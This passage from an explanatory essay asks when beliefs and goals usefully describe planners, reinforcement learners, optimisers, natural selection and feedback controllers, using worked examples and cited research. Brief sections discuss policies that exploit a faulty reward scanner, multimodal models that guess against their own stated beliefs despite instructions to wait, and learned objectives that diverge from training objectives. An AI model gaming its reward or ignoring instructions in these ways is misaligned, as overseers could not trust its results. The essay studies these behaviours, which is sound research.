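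Independent variation can still distinguish these two descriptions. If the corridor from B to G now takes 8 minutes and the program's map includes the change, the route through B takes 10 minutes and the other takes 6. The first description predicts that the robot will take B on only about 2% of its trips, while the second predicts 88%.

The translation can cause a more practical problem when events are partly random. Suppose a third corridor, C, runs straight from S to G and takes 1 minute half the time and 9 minutes otherwise. Its average of 5 minutes is worse than B's 4, but its probability of a good signal is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × e⁻⁹, or about 0.184, compared with 0.018 for B. If all three routes are equally likely at first, the program gives C a probability of about 0.90 when the signal is good. Given that the robot takes C and the signal is good, the program also calculates a probability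 of more than 0.999 that C will be fast. The true probability is 0.5, and the robot can't influence it.

In terms of belief and goal, this is wishful thinking, because the program has treated the success it is aiming for as evidence about the corridor. Levine's formulation avoids the problem by keeping belief and goal separate. Only real observations update the belief, and the program uses the goal distribution only to score policies, with the original probabilities unchanged. On cost alone, C then has a cost of 5 and B has a cost of 4, so the program chooses B.

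## Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner usually starts without the map and destination that a route planner has, and must learn from the rewards its actions bring. Some learners build something like a map as they learn and others do not, and this greatly affects how well a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits. In this section, "the system" means first the learner while it is learning, and later the policy that remains when learning stops.

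### Learning with and without a model

Suppose a robot at a junction can go left to a room with a parcel worth 1 point, or right to a room with a parcel worth 0.4 points. Moving along the corridors earns nothing.

Q-learning stores a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes that action and then always takes the best one available. After an action that brings reward *R* and leads to a new state *s*′, the program makes this change:

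Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*R* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracketed term, the temporal difference error, is the gap between the old estimate and one that uses the observed reward and next state. The formula resembles Bellman's equation but uses one experienced next state instead of a model of the environment.

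Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every value start at zero. On its first trip left, the robot collects the parcel in that room, and the value of collecting it there rises to 0.5. Q(L), the value of going left at the junction, stays at zero because the room's value was still zero when the robot arrived. On the second trip, Q(L) rises to 0.25. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes this as passing credit for rewards back through the actions that led to them. After many trips in both directions, Q(L) is close to 1 and Q(R) is close to 0.4.

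Policy gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly and do not need to estimate reward. Suppose the robot goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is a stored number. After a left turn that earns a total reward of *G*, the simplest method adds α*G* × (1 − the probability of left) to *d*, where α is the step size. If *d* starts at 0, *G* is 1 and α is 0.5, *d* becomes 0.25 and the probability of going left rises from 50% to 56%.

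Q-learning and policy gradients are model-free, meaning that the program does not learn a model of where each action leads. Butlin's example of a model-based learner, which does learn one, is R-Max. It keeps one table of the predicted state after each action and another of the predicted reward in each state. It chooses actions by forward search, working through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and taking the first step of the best one. At the junction, it finds that left leads to 1 point and right to 0.4, so it goes left, as the Q-learner does.

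### What a stored value could be

A value of 1 for Q(L) can reasonably count as a belief about future reward. It can be wrong, experience corrects it, and it affects what the robot does. The goal is then to get as much reward as possible. This description even passes a limited version of independent variation. If an engineer overwrites Q(L) with 0.3, the robot goes right. If she leaves the values alone but tells the robot to take the action with the lowest one, it also goes right, as a robot that wanted little reward would. (In a longer task this reversal would go wrong, because each stored value assumes that the robot will pick the highest value later.)

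The same number also looks like a desire. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desires" for whatever leads an agent to choose one possible action over another, and identifies them with the learned value function. That works for the agents it discusses, whose beliefs are in a separate model of the world, but a Q-learner has only the values. Q(L) will fall by the same amount whether someone removes the left-hand parcel or the hospital stops giving points for it.

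Q(L) therefore mixes facts with scoring, as the values in dynamic programming do, but here the program has no separate map from which to recover the facts. If we call Q(L) a belief, it is only the belief that going left will earn about 1 point. The junction's values don't represent parcels or rooms.

The number *d* in the policy gradient example is less like a belief, and "inclination" is probably a better word for it. Two robots that both go left 56% of the time may have received very different amounts of reward, so the probability does not estimate anything about the corridor.

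### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, because a rat that presses a lever may be trying to get food or may just have a habit. In a textbook passage quoted in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Sutton and Barto write that knowledge of the value of goals and the consequences of actions controls goal-directed behaviour, whereas stimuli trigger habits more or less automatically. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this distinction into two criteria in 1990. An action deserves an explanation in terms of belief and desire if it changes both when the outcome's value to the animal changes and when the link between action and outcome changes.

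Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the classic test of outcome value in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever and let the rats eat pellets freely. After one group ate, they injected those rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the rats stopped eating the pellets. Finally, they put the lever back but disconnected it from the food. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the others.

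The lever was disconnected during the test, so no pellets arrived and the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They seem to have combined what they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses, instead of 100, kept pressing despite the devaluation. The same action can apparently begin as goal-directed and become a habit.

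Engineers also teach the lessons separately in the robot's version of this experiment. They remove the parcel from the left-hand room and repeatedly carry the robot straight there until it has learned that the room is worth 0. They then return it to the junction, where Q(L) is still 1.

| Choice at the junction | Q(L) before | Q(R) | Q-learner | Q(L) after | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Left | 0.5 | Right |
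| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Left | 0.25 | Right |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Right | 0.25 | Right |

The planner calculates that left now leads to 0 and switches at once. The Q-learner has the same information about the room, but it updates Q(L) only when it goes left. The first trip changes Q(L) to 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 1) = 0.5, still higher than 0.4, so the robot makes a second wasted trip.

Changing the link between action and outcome can cause a worse failure. Suppose the engineers restore both parcels but swap the corridors, so that left leads to the room worth 0.4. A planner with an updated model goes right immediately. The Q-learner's Q(L) falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, approaching 0.4 but never going below it. Unless the Q-learner sometimes explores, it will always go left and never update Q(R), even though right is now worth 1.

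The description "it wants the parcel and believes that left leads to it" therefore fits the planner well and the Q-learner poorly, though both made the same choices before the change. The description "it expects 1 point from going left" correctly predicts the Q-learner's wasted trips, but using it requires knowing the stored values and the update rule, which is practically the mechanical description already.

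The boundary is not always this sharp. Many Q-learning programs store past experiences and replay them between actions. Replaying an old trip from the junction would correct Q(L) before the robot next had to choose, but only because the stored trip records where turning left leads, and that record is a small piece of a model. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* prefers to describe a smooth spectrum, noting that strong model-free game-playing programs also seem fairly goal-directed.

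### Minimal agency and acting for reasons

Butlin sets a lower standard than the devaluation test because he wants to find the most basic difference between agents and everything else. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action requires learning. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an internal state that correlates with them, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. Dretske concludes that the bird's belief about the pellets then governs its pecking.

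Butlin objects that an image classifier would also qualify. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to output "panda" when in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its training gave it the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner has to discover which outputs lead to situations where more reward is available. Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that its function must be to improve some form of feedback over a whole episode.

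Q-learning meets this condition by passing credit back to earlier actions, and R-Max meets it by searching forwards. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not meet it, because its choices do not change the machines. By the same reasoning, Bayesian optimisation would not count as an agent, although a belief-goal description fits it very well. Butlin also excludes a planner that receives its model from a programmer, because it learns nothing.

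On this account, a trained policy remains an agent after engineers switch off learning, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. A network trained to copy that policy from labelled examples is not an agent, even if it gives the same output for every input. Butlin accepts this consequence because he thinks agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions.

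The devaluation test concerns only what a system does now, so its verdicts differ from Butlin's in both directions.

| System | Minimal agent for Butlin | Switches at once when an outcome loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Yes | No |
| Learner with forward search | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a supplied model | No | Yes, if someone updates the model |
| Lookup table copied from a Q-learner | No | No |

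The right-hand column is more useful for predicting behaviour. A system's history matters for prediction only if it affects what the system will do next. It does in the case of a Q-learner that can still correct its values, unlike a copied table. Butlin's account gives a reason to call reinforcement learners agents, but no reason to think that treating them as rational would help much in predicting their behaviour.

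Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), argues that systems that use a model for forward search can do something more, which one may reasonably call acting for reasons. The junction example supports this. The planner goes left because left leads to the room and the room is worth 1, and it stops going left if either of these changes. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would reserve the word "agency" for systems like this, since it treats the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as essential. On this view, a plain Q-learner would not be an agent.

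A more ambitious claim is that even model-free agents, which typically just look up an action for their situation, can have intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention and uses the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents from their behaviour. The claim has some support in the case of the Q-learner, because going left has a high value only because parcels followed it. But someone who goes left in order to get a parcel will normally stop once they learn that the parcel has gone, whereas the Q-learner goes left twice more. Saying that the robot goes left in order to get the parcel explains how it acquired that tendency but mispredicts its next two choices. If the Q-learner has intent, it has it over a long stretch of learning and not in each choice.

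### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

A frozen policy usually receives no reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume a policy was pursuing reward during training either. In the policy gradient example, the reward *G* multiplies the change to *d*, but the policy never receives *G* as an input. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A robot that earns points for parcels might therefore come to pursue parcels, or it might only acquire a tendency to turn left.

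*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* reaches a similar conclusion about planners, which is more surprising because planners do choose actions for their predicted reward. However, the planners it considers cannot query the true reward function about imagined events. They have to learn from experience what is valuable, so they may come to desire the things that preceded reward rather than reward itself.

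The essay suggests one reason, which it calls "finders keepers", why a learner might not come to value reward itself. Suppose the robot has learned that delivering a parcel brings 1 point. Later it discovers that a counter in its memory goes up by 1 with each delivery. The parcel already predicts the whole point, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the counter gains no value. This depends on the order of events, since a learner that noticed the counter early might come to value it. According to the essay, a desire for reward, if it does appear, will probably be one of several desires.

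One reply to Turner is that a policy that aimed at points would score just as well in training as one that aimed at parcels, and might score better. If a faulty scanner sometimes counted a parcel twice, training would favour policies that exploited the fault. Turner's argument also does not apply to a planner that scores imagined outcomes with a reward function supplied by its programmer, since the search maximises that function directly. The argument is strongest as a warning against inferring a policy's goal from its training objective. It doesn't show that no policy pursues reward. To find out whether a particular policy does, someone has to test it or look inside it, as with the red and blue doors.

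### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that had learned the game by model-free methods. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but its design let it do several rounds of computation before each move and keep its internal state for the next one. They counted the network as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on the result.

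Bush and colleagues looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a given square, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stored for that square, but it did far better than a probe that read the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

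A network may contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also tested whether editing the plans changed the network's behaviour. They designed levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then added the probes' patterns to the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The player walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

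*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network has separate internal maps of the board for different directions of movement, and a high number on a square means a box there will move in that map's direction. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls contribute negative numbers, which can spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 maps that hold paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 maps.

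The weights that extend a path encode where each push will move a box, which is part of a model of the game. "Model-free" therefore describes how engineers trained the network, and a network trained this way can still learn part of a model. Such a policy might pass a devaluation test that a plain table of Q-values would fail, but nobody can tell whether it would from the name of the training method.

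The network's apparent goal also differs slightly from its training objective. In training, the player lost 0.1 points for every move, so shorter solutions scored higher. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers along a path do not depend on its length. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect a target to a box sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make the player take the longer of two paths. The description "it wants to finish in as few moves as possible" predicts most of the network's routes, but not that one.

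Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a search and an objective of its own. Their evidence makes the search fairly clear, but the objective is less clear because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its evaluation, and no separate number represents the preference for short routes. The edits also changed the plan directly, rather than changing a belief or a goal and letting the network plan again. A closer test would alter only the network's record of a wall, then only its record of what counts as a target. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

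Probes can also detect goals that are not the network's own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on unlabelled records to predict the behaviour of goal-directed agents. Probes could identify an agent's current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network. Since the network was predicting other agents, the subgoal is better understood as part of its beliefs about them than as its own goal.

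### Beliefs inside trained agents

A Sokoban player can see the whole board, but when part of the state is hidden, a policy with memory can revise its beliefs even after its weights are frozen. In an early demonstration, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on many small prediction and gambling problems, so that each network learned to adapt to a new problem using only its memory. The trained networks behaved much like the ideal Bayesian solutions, and the internal states of the two corresponded approximately. The networks' memory is like the counter at the fork, whose integer an observer could interpret as a probability, except that it came from training rather than an engineer's design.

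Researchers have since found similar structure in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a 2024 result that a small transformer trained to predict the next symbol contains a linear image of an ideal observer's belief states. It also cites a warning that models can pass the standard tests for a world model even when their internal state is incoherent.

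A belief also has to affect what the system does, and this effect can be weak. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied models that process images and text. In one task, a model lifts one cup at a time to find a hidden object, and before each action it writes down which cups are still possible. After it has lifted two of four cups without finding the object, a guess has a one-half chance of being right, while lifting another cup would show where the object is. Across the models and tasks, untrained models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still named several possibilities. The models had been instructed to wait, so a goal of following those instructions does not explain the guesses, but a strong preference for finishing early might.

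Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a reward based on the exact probabilities. With two cups left, lifting another cup scores about 0, and naming a cup scores about −7 even if the guess is right. The reward does not depend on the written list. After training, the models named a cup on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, although their lists were not consistently more accurate. Training had mainly changed how well their actions matched their stated beliefs.

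This agreement does not prove that the list guides the action, since both could depend on something else inside the model. But the model receives its previous list as input at the next turn, so a judge could change "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" and check whether the model stops searching. If it lifts another cup anyway, it may be relying on its record of earlier observations, which it also has, and the judge would have to change that record too.

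## Gradient descent, evolution and feedback control

Gradient descent trained many of the networks in the previous section, but the training procedure contains much less that could serve as a belief. The same is true of natural selection and of the simple devices that keep an engine at a steady speed. It is easy to name a goal for each of these systems but hard to find any information that the system has and acts on.

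### A run that remembers only where it is

Suppose a program minimises *x*² starting from *x* = 1. The slope at *x* is 2*x*, and with a step size of 0.1 each step replaces *x* with *x* − 0.1 × 2*x*, which is 0.8*x*. The program moves to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512. Only the current point changes and carries over from one step to the next, so a new run started at 0.64 would continue exactly as the old one would have from there.

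The current point is more like the position of Flint's ball as it rolls into a valley than a belief about where the minimum lies. If it were such a belief, the program would think it was already at the minimum and have no reason to move. Some philosophers define goal-directed systems in much the same way as Flint defines optimising ones. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that no version of their definition has ruled out cases like a marble rolling down a bowl while also identifying a single goal and allowing for goals that are never reached.

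The step size is a better candidate for a belief. Each step goes to the lowest point of a parabola that matches the function's height and slope at the current point and has a curvature of 1 divided by the step size, here 10. At *x* = 1 this parabola is 1 + 2(*x* − 1) + 5(*x* − 1)², which is lowest at 0.8. An observer could therefore say that the program believes the curvature is 10. The true curvature is 2, so a program with the corresponding step size of 0.5 would reach zero in one step. With a step size of 1.1, the supposed belief is that the curvature is only about 0.9, and the program overshoots to −1.2, then to 1.44, and moves further from zero with each step.

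This explains the overshoot, but nothing during the run can correct the step size. An engineer may also have chosen 0.1 out of caution, without any opinion about the curvature. As with the inflated estimates in A*, the same number could reflect either a belief or a preference.

### Methods that estimate the curvature

Quasi-Newton methods do revise this number. They store an estimate of the inverse curvature and multiply the slope by it to get the next step. In one variable, the new estimate is the last change in *x* divided by the resulting change in slope. When *x* moves from 1 to 0.8, the slope falls from 2 to 1.6, so the estimate becomes −0.2/−0.4 = 0.5.

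| | Gradient descent: point | Quasi-Newton: point | Quasi-Newton: stored inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| After one step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| After two steps | 0.64 | 0 | 0.5 |

With many variables, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian. *CGD* (2025) gives the update formulas for BFGS and DFP, two methods that correct an estimate of the inverse Hessian after every step.

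The stored estimate passes the test of independent variation. If an engineer resets it to 0.1 after the first step, the quasi-Newton program goes to 0.64 instead of 0. If she instead changes only the objective, to (*x* − 3)², the program goes straight from 0.8 to the new minimum at 3, because the curvature is still 2 and the estimate it learned still applies. Plain gradient descent would only reach 1.24.

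Philipp Hennig and Martin Kiefel showed in *Quasi-Newton Methods* (2012) that many of these methods approximate Bayesian linear regression, each with different prior assumptions. In one variable, the program starts with a normal distribution over the curvature and treats each change in slope as the curvature times the change in *x*. The observation above then moves the mean to 2. This assumes that the curvature is constant along the step and that the program measures slopes without error. With many variables, each step reveals the curvature only in the direction of travel, so the rest has to come from the prior.

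The Bayesian reading also helped Hennig and Kiefel find a weakness in the classical methods, which only partly build in the fact that a Hessian is normally symmetric. They used this finding to design a new algorithm that performed better but needed slightly more computation, so describing the method as inference was useful for engineering.

A program can move this way without storing a belief about curvature. Hennig's *Probabilistic Interpretation of Linear Solvers* (2014) cites a proof that BFGS and the conjugate gradient method visit the same points on quadratic objectives, if BFGS starts from the identity matrix and each step goes to the lowest point in its direction. The conjugate gradient method never stores an estimate of the Hessian. An observer who saw only the points could attribute the same beliefs to both programs, even though only BFGS stores an estimate that an engineer could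 overwrite.

Stochastic gradient descent, which uses noisy slopes computed from small samples of data, has a different Bayesian reading. Suppose each slope of *x*² includes an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. With a fixed step size α, the point never settles. Its long-run variance *V* must satisfy

*V* = (1 − 2α)²*V* + α², so *V* = α / (4(1 − α))

For a step size of 0.1, the variance is about 0.028, so the point typically stays within about 0.17 of the minimum. In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei proposed using this scatter to approximate a Bayesian posterior. They took the objective to be the negative logarithm of the posterior, and assumed that the objective is roughly quadratic near the minimum, that the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, and that the steps are small. An engineer can then choose the step size that brings the scatter closest to the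 posterior.

The program holds only one point at a time. The distribution exists only in a record of many points, so the program cannot use it to decide where to go next. If an engineer doubles the step size to 0.2, the variance rises to about 0.063, although the program has no less evidence than before. A statistician can use the scatter to judge how uncertain to be, but it is not a belief that guides the program.

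### Evolution and Bayes' rule

In the simplest model of natural selection, each variant's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness, meaning its average number of offspring:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

This is the replicator equation for separate generations. Suppose variants A and B each make up half the population and have fitnesses of 2 and 1. The mean fitness is 1.5, so the shares become 0.5 × 2/1.5 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 1/3. After another generation they are 0.8 and 0.2.

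The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the old share as the prior, fitness as the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and mean fitness as the overall probability of the evidence. (Fitness can exceed 1, but only the ratios matter.) The two match because the equation also gives the probability that a randomly chosen offspring had a parent of a given type, which a biologist could work out with Bayes' rule. If she picks a parent at random, it is an A with probability 1/2. If she picks an offspring at random instead, its parent was an A with probability 2/3, because the As had twice as many offspring.

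This does not give the population a belief, because a share of 2/3 is only how common A is and cannot be wrong in the way a map or a stored curvature can. The parallel also leaves no separate goal, because fitness is already treated as the evidence. Changing the fitness of A would change both the supposed evidence and the supposed goal.

The parallel weakens further when fitness depends on which variants are common. Suppose a fraction *p* of a population cooperates. Cooperators have a fitness of 1 + 2*p*, and free-riders, who benefit without contributing, have 2 + 2*p*. If *p* starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.4 in one generation. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis would depend on the hypothesis's prior probability, which ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not allow. Selection also fails to increase mean fitness, its supposed goal. Mean fitness is 2 + *p*, so it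 falls as the free-riders spread.

Okasha rejects the idea that the evolutionary process has goals, but he defends some talk of organisms having goals. Biologists might say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she expects them to die and would rather save her resources. Okasha thinks biologists can use such talk to describe the behaviour's evolutionary function without claiming that the rat reasons this way. He argues that it is useful if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal.

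An ant infected with a liver fluke lacks this unity. Most of its behaviour helps it to survive and reproduce, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat it, which allows the parasite to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the ant as pursuing one goal would misunderstand its behaviour. Okasha's condition concerns organisms, but populations generally don't meet it either, since A can increase its share only at B's expense.

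This kind of goal does not show that an organism has beliefs, even if the organism is well unified. Portia spiders make detours to reach prey they can no longer see, as if they had planned a route. Okasha reports experiments showing that they follow a rule of thumb based on horizontal lines in their field of vision. The detour has an evolutionary function, but describing it as a plan gets the mechanism wrong.

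Unlike natural selection, the optimisation programs called evolution strategies store a probability distribution from which they draw candidates. They shift this distribution towards the candidates that score best. Suppose such a program is minimising *x*² with a normal distribution of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and draws 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6. If it moves the mean to the average of the best two, the new mean is 0.65. With the objective (*x* − 3)², the same four candidates would move the mean to 1.4. The stored mean and the objective are separate parts of the program, since an engineer can change either without changing the other.

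The distribution is easier to understand as a plan for where to look next than as a belief about where the best answer lies, because its width does not always behave like uncertainty. In CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, the distribution widens when successive moves point in the same direction, because larger steps would then save time. Steady progress would be an odd reason for a program to become less certain of the answer. The distribution depends on past results and guides later choices, but it need not represent how likely each answer is.

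### Watt's governor

Like gradient descent, feedback control corrects an error step by step, but it acts on a physical system. James Watt's governor for steam engines has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

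It is natural to say that the governor wants to keep the engine at a certain speed, but this is only approximately right. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard simplified set of equations for it. At a steady speed ω, with the arms at an angle ψ from the vertical,

*k* cos ψ = *G* and *n*²ω² = *g* / (*l* cos ψ)

where *G* is the load on the engine, *n* is the gear ratio, *l* is the length of the arms, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* relates the valve to the engine's power. Together these give *n*²ω² = *gk*/(*lG*). If the load rises by 10%, the speed settles about 5% lower. Someone who expects the governor to restore 100 revolutions a minute will be wrong by about 5, while the equations predict the shortfall.

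The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does its job without representing anything, and that minds might work similarly. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes his contrast between Watt's device and a computational governor, which would measure the speed and then calculate how to adjust it. The arm angle normally rises and falls with the engine's speed, but van Gelder held that "mere correlation does not make something a representation". His test was whether calling the angle a representation helps to explain how the system works. He also pointed out that the angle and the speed do not match while the arms are still moving, which is when the engine most needs correcting.

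The point about timing is a weak argument against belief, because a belief can be out of date, as the hospital robot's map was after someone locked the door. The arm angle does reasonably well on his main test in at least one case. If the belt that drives the spindle breaks, the balls drop, the valve opens fully and the engine races. The description "it believes that the engine has stopped and wants it to go faster" predicts this correctly.

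But the belief and the goal are hard to vary separately. Suppose an engineer doubles the gear ratio, so that the spindle turns twice as fast for each turn of the engine. The engine will settle at half its previous speed. One observer could say that the governor now overestimates the speed by a factor of two, and another that it now wants half the speed. Both descriptions predict the same valve movements, and the governor has no separate records of measured and desired speed that would show which is right. A digital governor might store the two separately.

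In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, William Bechtel, who disagreed with van Gelder about the governor, discusses how representations also stand in for things outside a system, so that the system can use the representations when those things are absent. A route planner can do this with its map of a distant corridor, but the governor's arms cannot keep a record of the engine's speed once the spindle stops turning.

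In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) reply to van Gelder that the governor both represents and computes. They argue that treating it this way explains the design of its linkage and puts mechanical, digital and human controllers in one class. In their theory, however, a representation must have a user, and for the governor that user is the engine, standing in for the engineer who designed the system. Their account may explain the engineer's choices without giving the governor any beliefs. They also accept that one can explain a control system's outward behaviour without this abstract layer.

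### Writing the governor as inference

Baltieri and colleagues tried a more ambitious description, using the free energy principle associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The principle describes living things as if they minimised variational free energy, which measures roughly how badly observations fit a probability model of their causes. In simple cases, it is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. A system can reduce the error by revising its estimate or by acting to change what it observes. Active inference is the version of the theory that covers both.

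In their model, the governor observes the arm angle ψ and attributes it to a hidden state, which it expects to return to a target angle ψ₀ at a rate α. If μ is its estimate of the hidden state, the free energy near equilibrium is, apart from a constant,

*F* = ½[*p*(ψ − μ)² + *q*α²(μ − ψ₀)²]

where *p* and *q* are weights. The first term penalises an estimate that differs from the observation, and the second penalises one that differs from the target.

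Suppose both weights are 1, the target is 40° and the observed angle is 50°. If α is 0.1, *F* is lowest when μ is about 49.9°, so the estimate nearly matches the observation and the system has almost no error left to correct. If α is 10, *F* is lowest when μ is about 40.1°, so the estimate stays close to the target and only action can remove the remaining error.

Baltieri and colleagues assume a very large α, which fixes the estimate at the target. They then choose the weight *p* and the effect of action on the angle so that the equation for action matches the standard equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium. But these assumptions remove nearly everything that could count as belief, because the estimate stays at the target whatever the governor observes and so is no different from the goal.

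They say that looking for a model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the uncertainties and the value of α are part of the observer's description. They note that one could even treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Their main criticism of the theory is that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, so such a description explains little about cognition. Saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before applying the right force would be similarly unhelpful.

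A defender can reply that some of these descriptions are more substantial than others. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes systems that *have* a model and use it for inference from systems that an observer can only describe as *being* a model. It places the governor in the second group, and suggests attributing a model to a system when doing so leads to new, testable predictions. This standard is sensible, but it means that the predictions justify the attribution, and the free energy principle alone does not.

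### The good-regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to offer a way to prove that controllers have models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a different theorem that applies to every good regulator, but with a weaker meaning of "model".

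In their model, time moves in steps and nothing happens at random. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the system and its environment, such as those in which an engine's speed is acceptable. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty "regulating set" of states that the system and its environment never leave once they start in it.

A hypothetical governor has a valve that is either open or closed. The engine's speed rises by 1 at each step if the valve is open and falls by 1 if it is closed, and speeds from 2 to 4 are acceptable. After each step, a sensor reads "low" for 2 or less, "middle" for 3 and "high" for 4 or more. The valve opens on "low", closes on "high" and otherwise stays as it is.

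| Speed | Valve | Next speed | Sensor reading | Next valve position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open | 3 | Middle | Open |
| 3 | Open | 4 | High | Closed |
| 4 | Closed | 3 | Middle | Closed |
| 3 | Closed | 2 | Low | Open |

These four combinations of speed and valve position form a regulating set. To find the governor's supposed beliefs, the observer lists the speeds that occur with each valve position. When the valve is open, the governor "believes" that the speed is 2 or 3, and when it is closed, that the speed is 3 or 4. Each "belief" is a list of possible speeds without probabilities.

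These beliefs also update consistently. If the valve is open and the sensor then reads "high", someone who believed the speed was 2 or 3 could work out that it is now 4. The valve closes, and the new belief, that the speed is 3 or 4, is correct but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information as long as it never rules out a speed that its earlier belief and the new reading leave open.

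The general proof uses the same reasoning. If an environment state is possible according to the current belief, it forms a pair with the system's state that is in the regulating set. The next pair must also be in that set, so the next environment state is possible according to the next belief. Because the regulating set lies within the good set, the system always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. The converse also holds, so a regulating set and beliefs of this kind are equivalent descriptions.

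Saying that an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs therefore adds nothing to the claim that it can regulate. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and the regulating set. They also apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, however complicated the surroundings are. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues regard the doorstop's model as trivial but do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

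The invented governor falls between these two cases, since its belief changes but has only two possible values. If its sensor jams on "middle" while the valve is open, the valve will stay open and the speed will keep rising past 4. An observer can explain this by saying that the governor still believes the speed is 2 or 3. This explanation also suggests a repair: with a working sensor and the valve open, "middle" cannot occur twice in a row, so a governor that stored its previous reading could detect the fault. But an engineer who knew only the valve's rule could have predicted the rising speed just as easily.

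## Comparing the two descriptions on observed behaviour

An engineer can overwrite a program's estimate of curvature or inspect a governor's linkage, but an observer who can only watch a system has to compare the two descriptions by how well they predict its behaviour. Each description must therefore give a probability for every action, so that the observer can score it.

### Agents and devices

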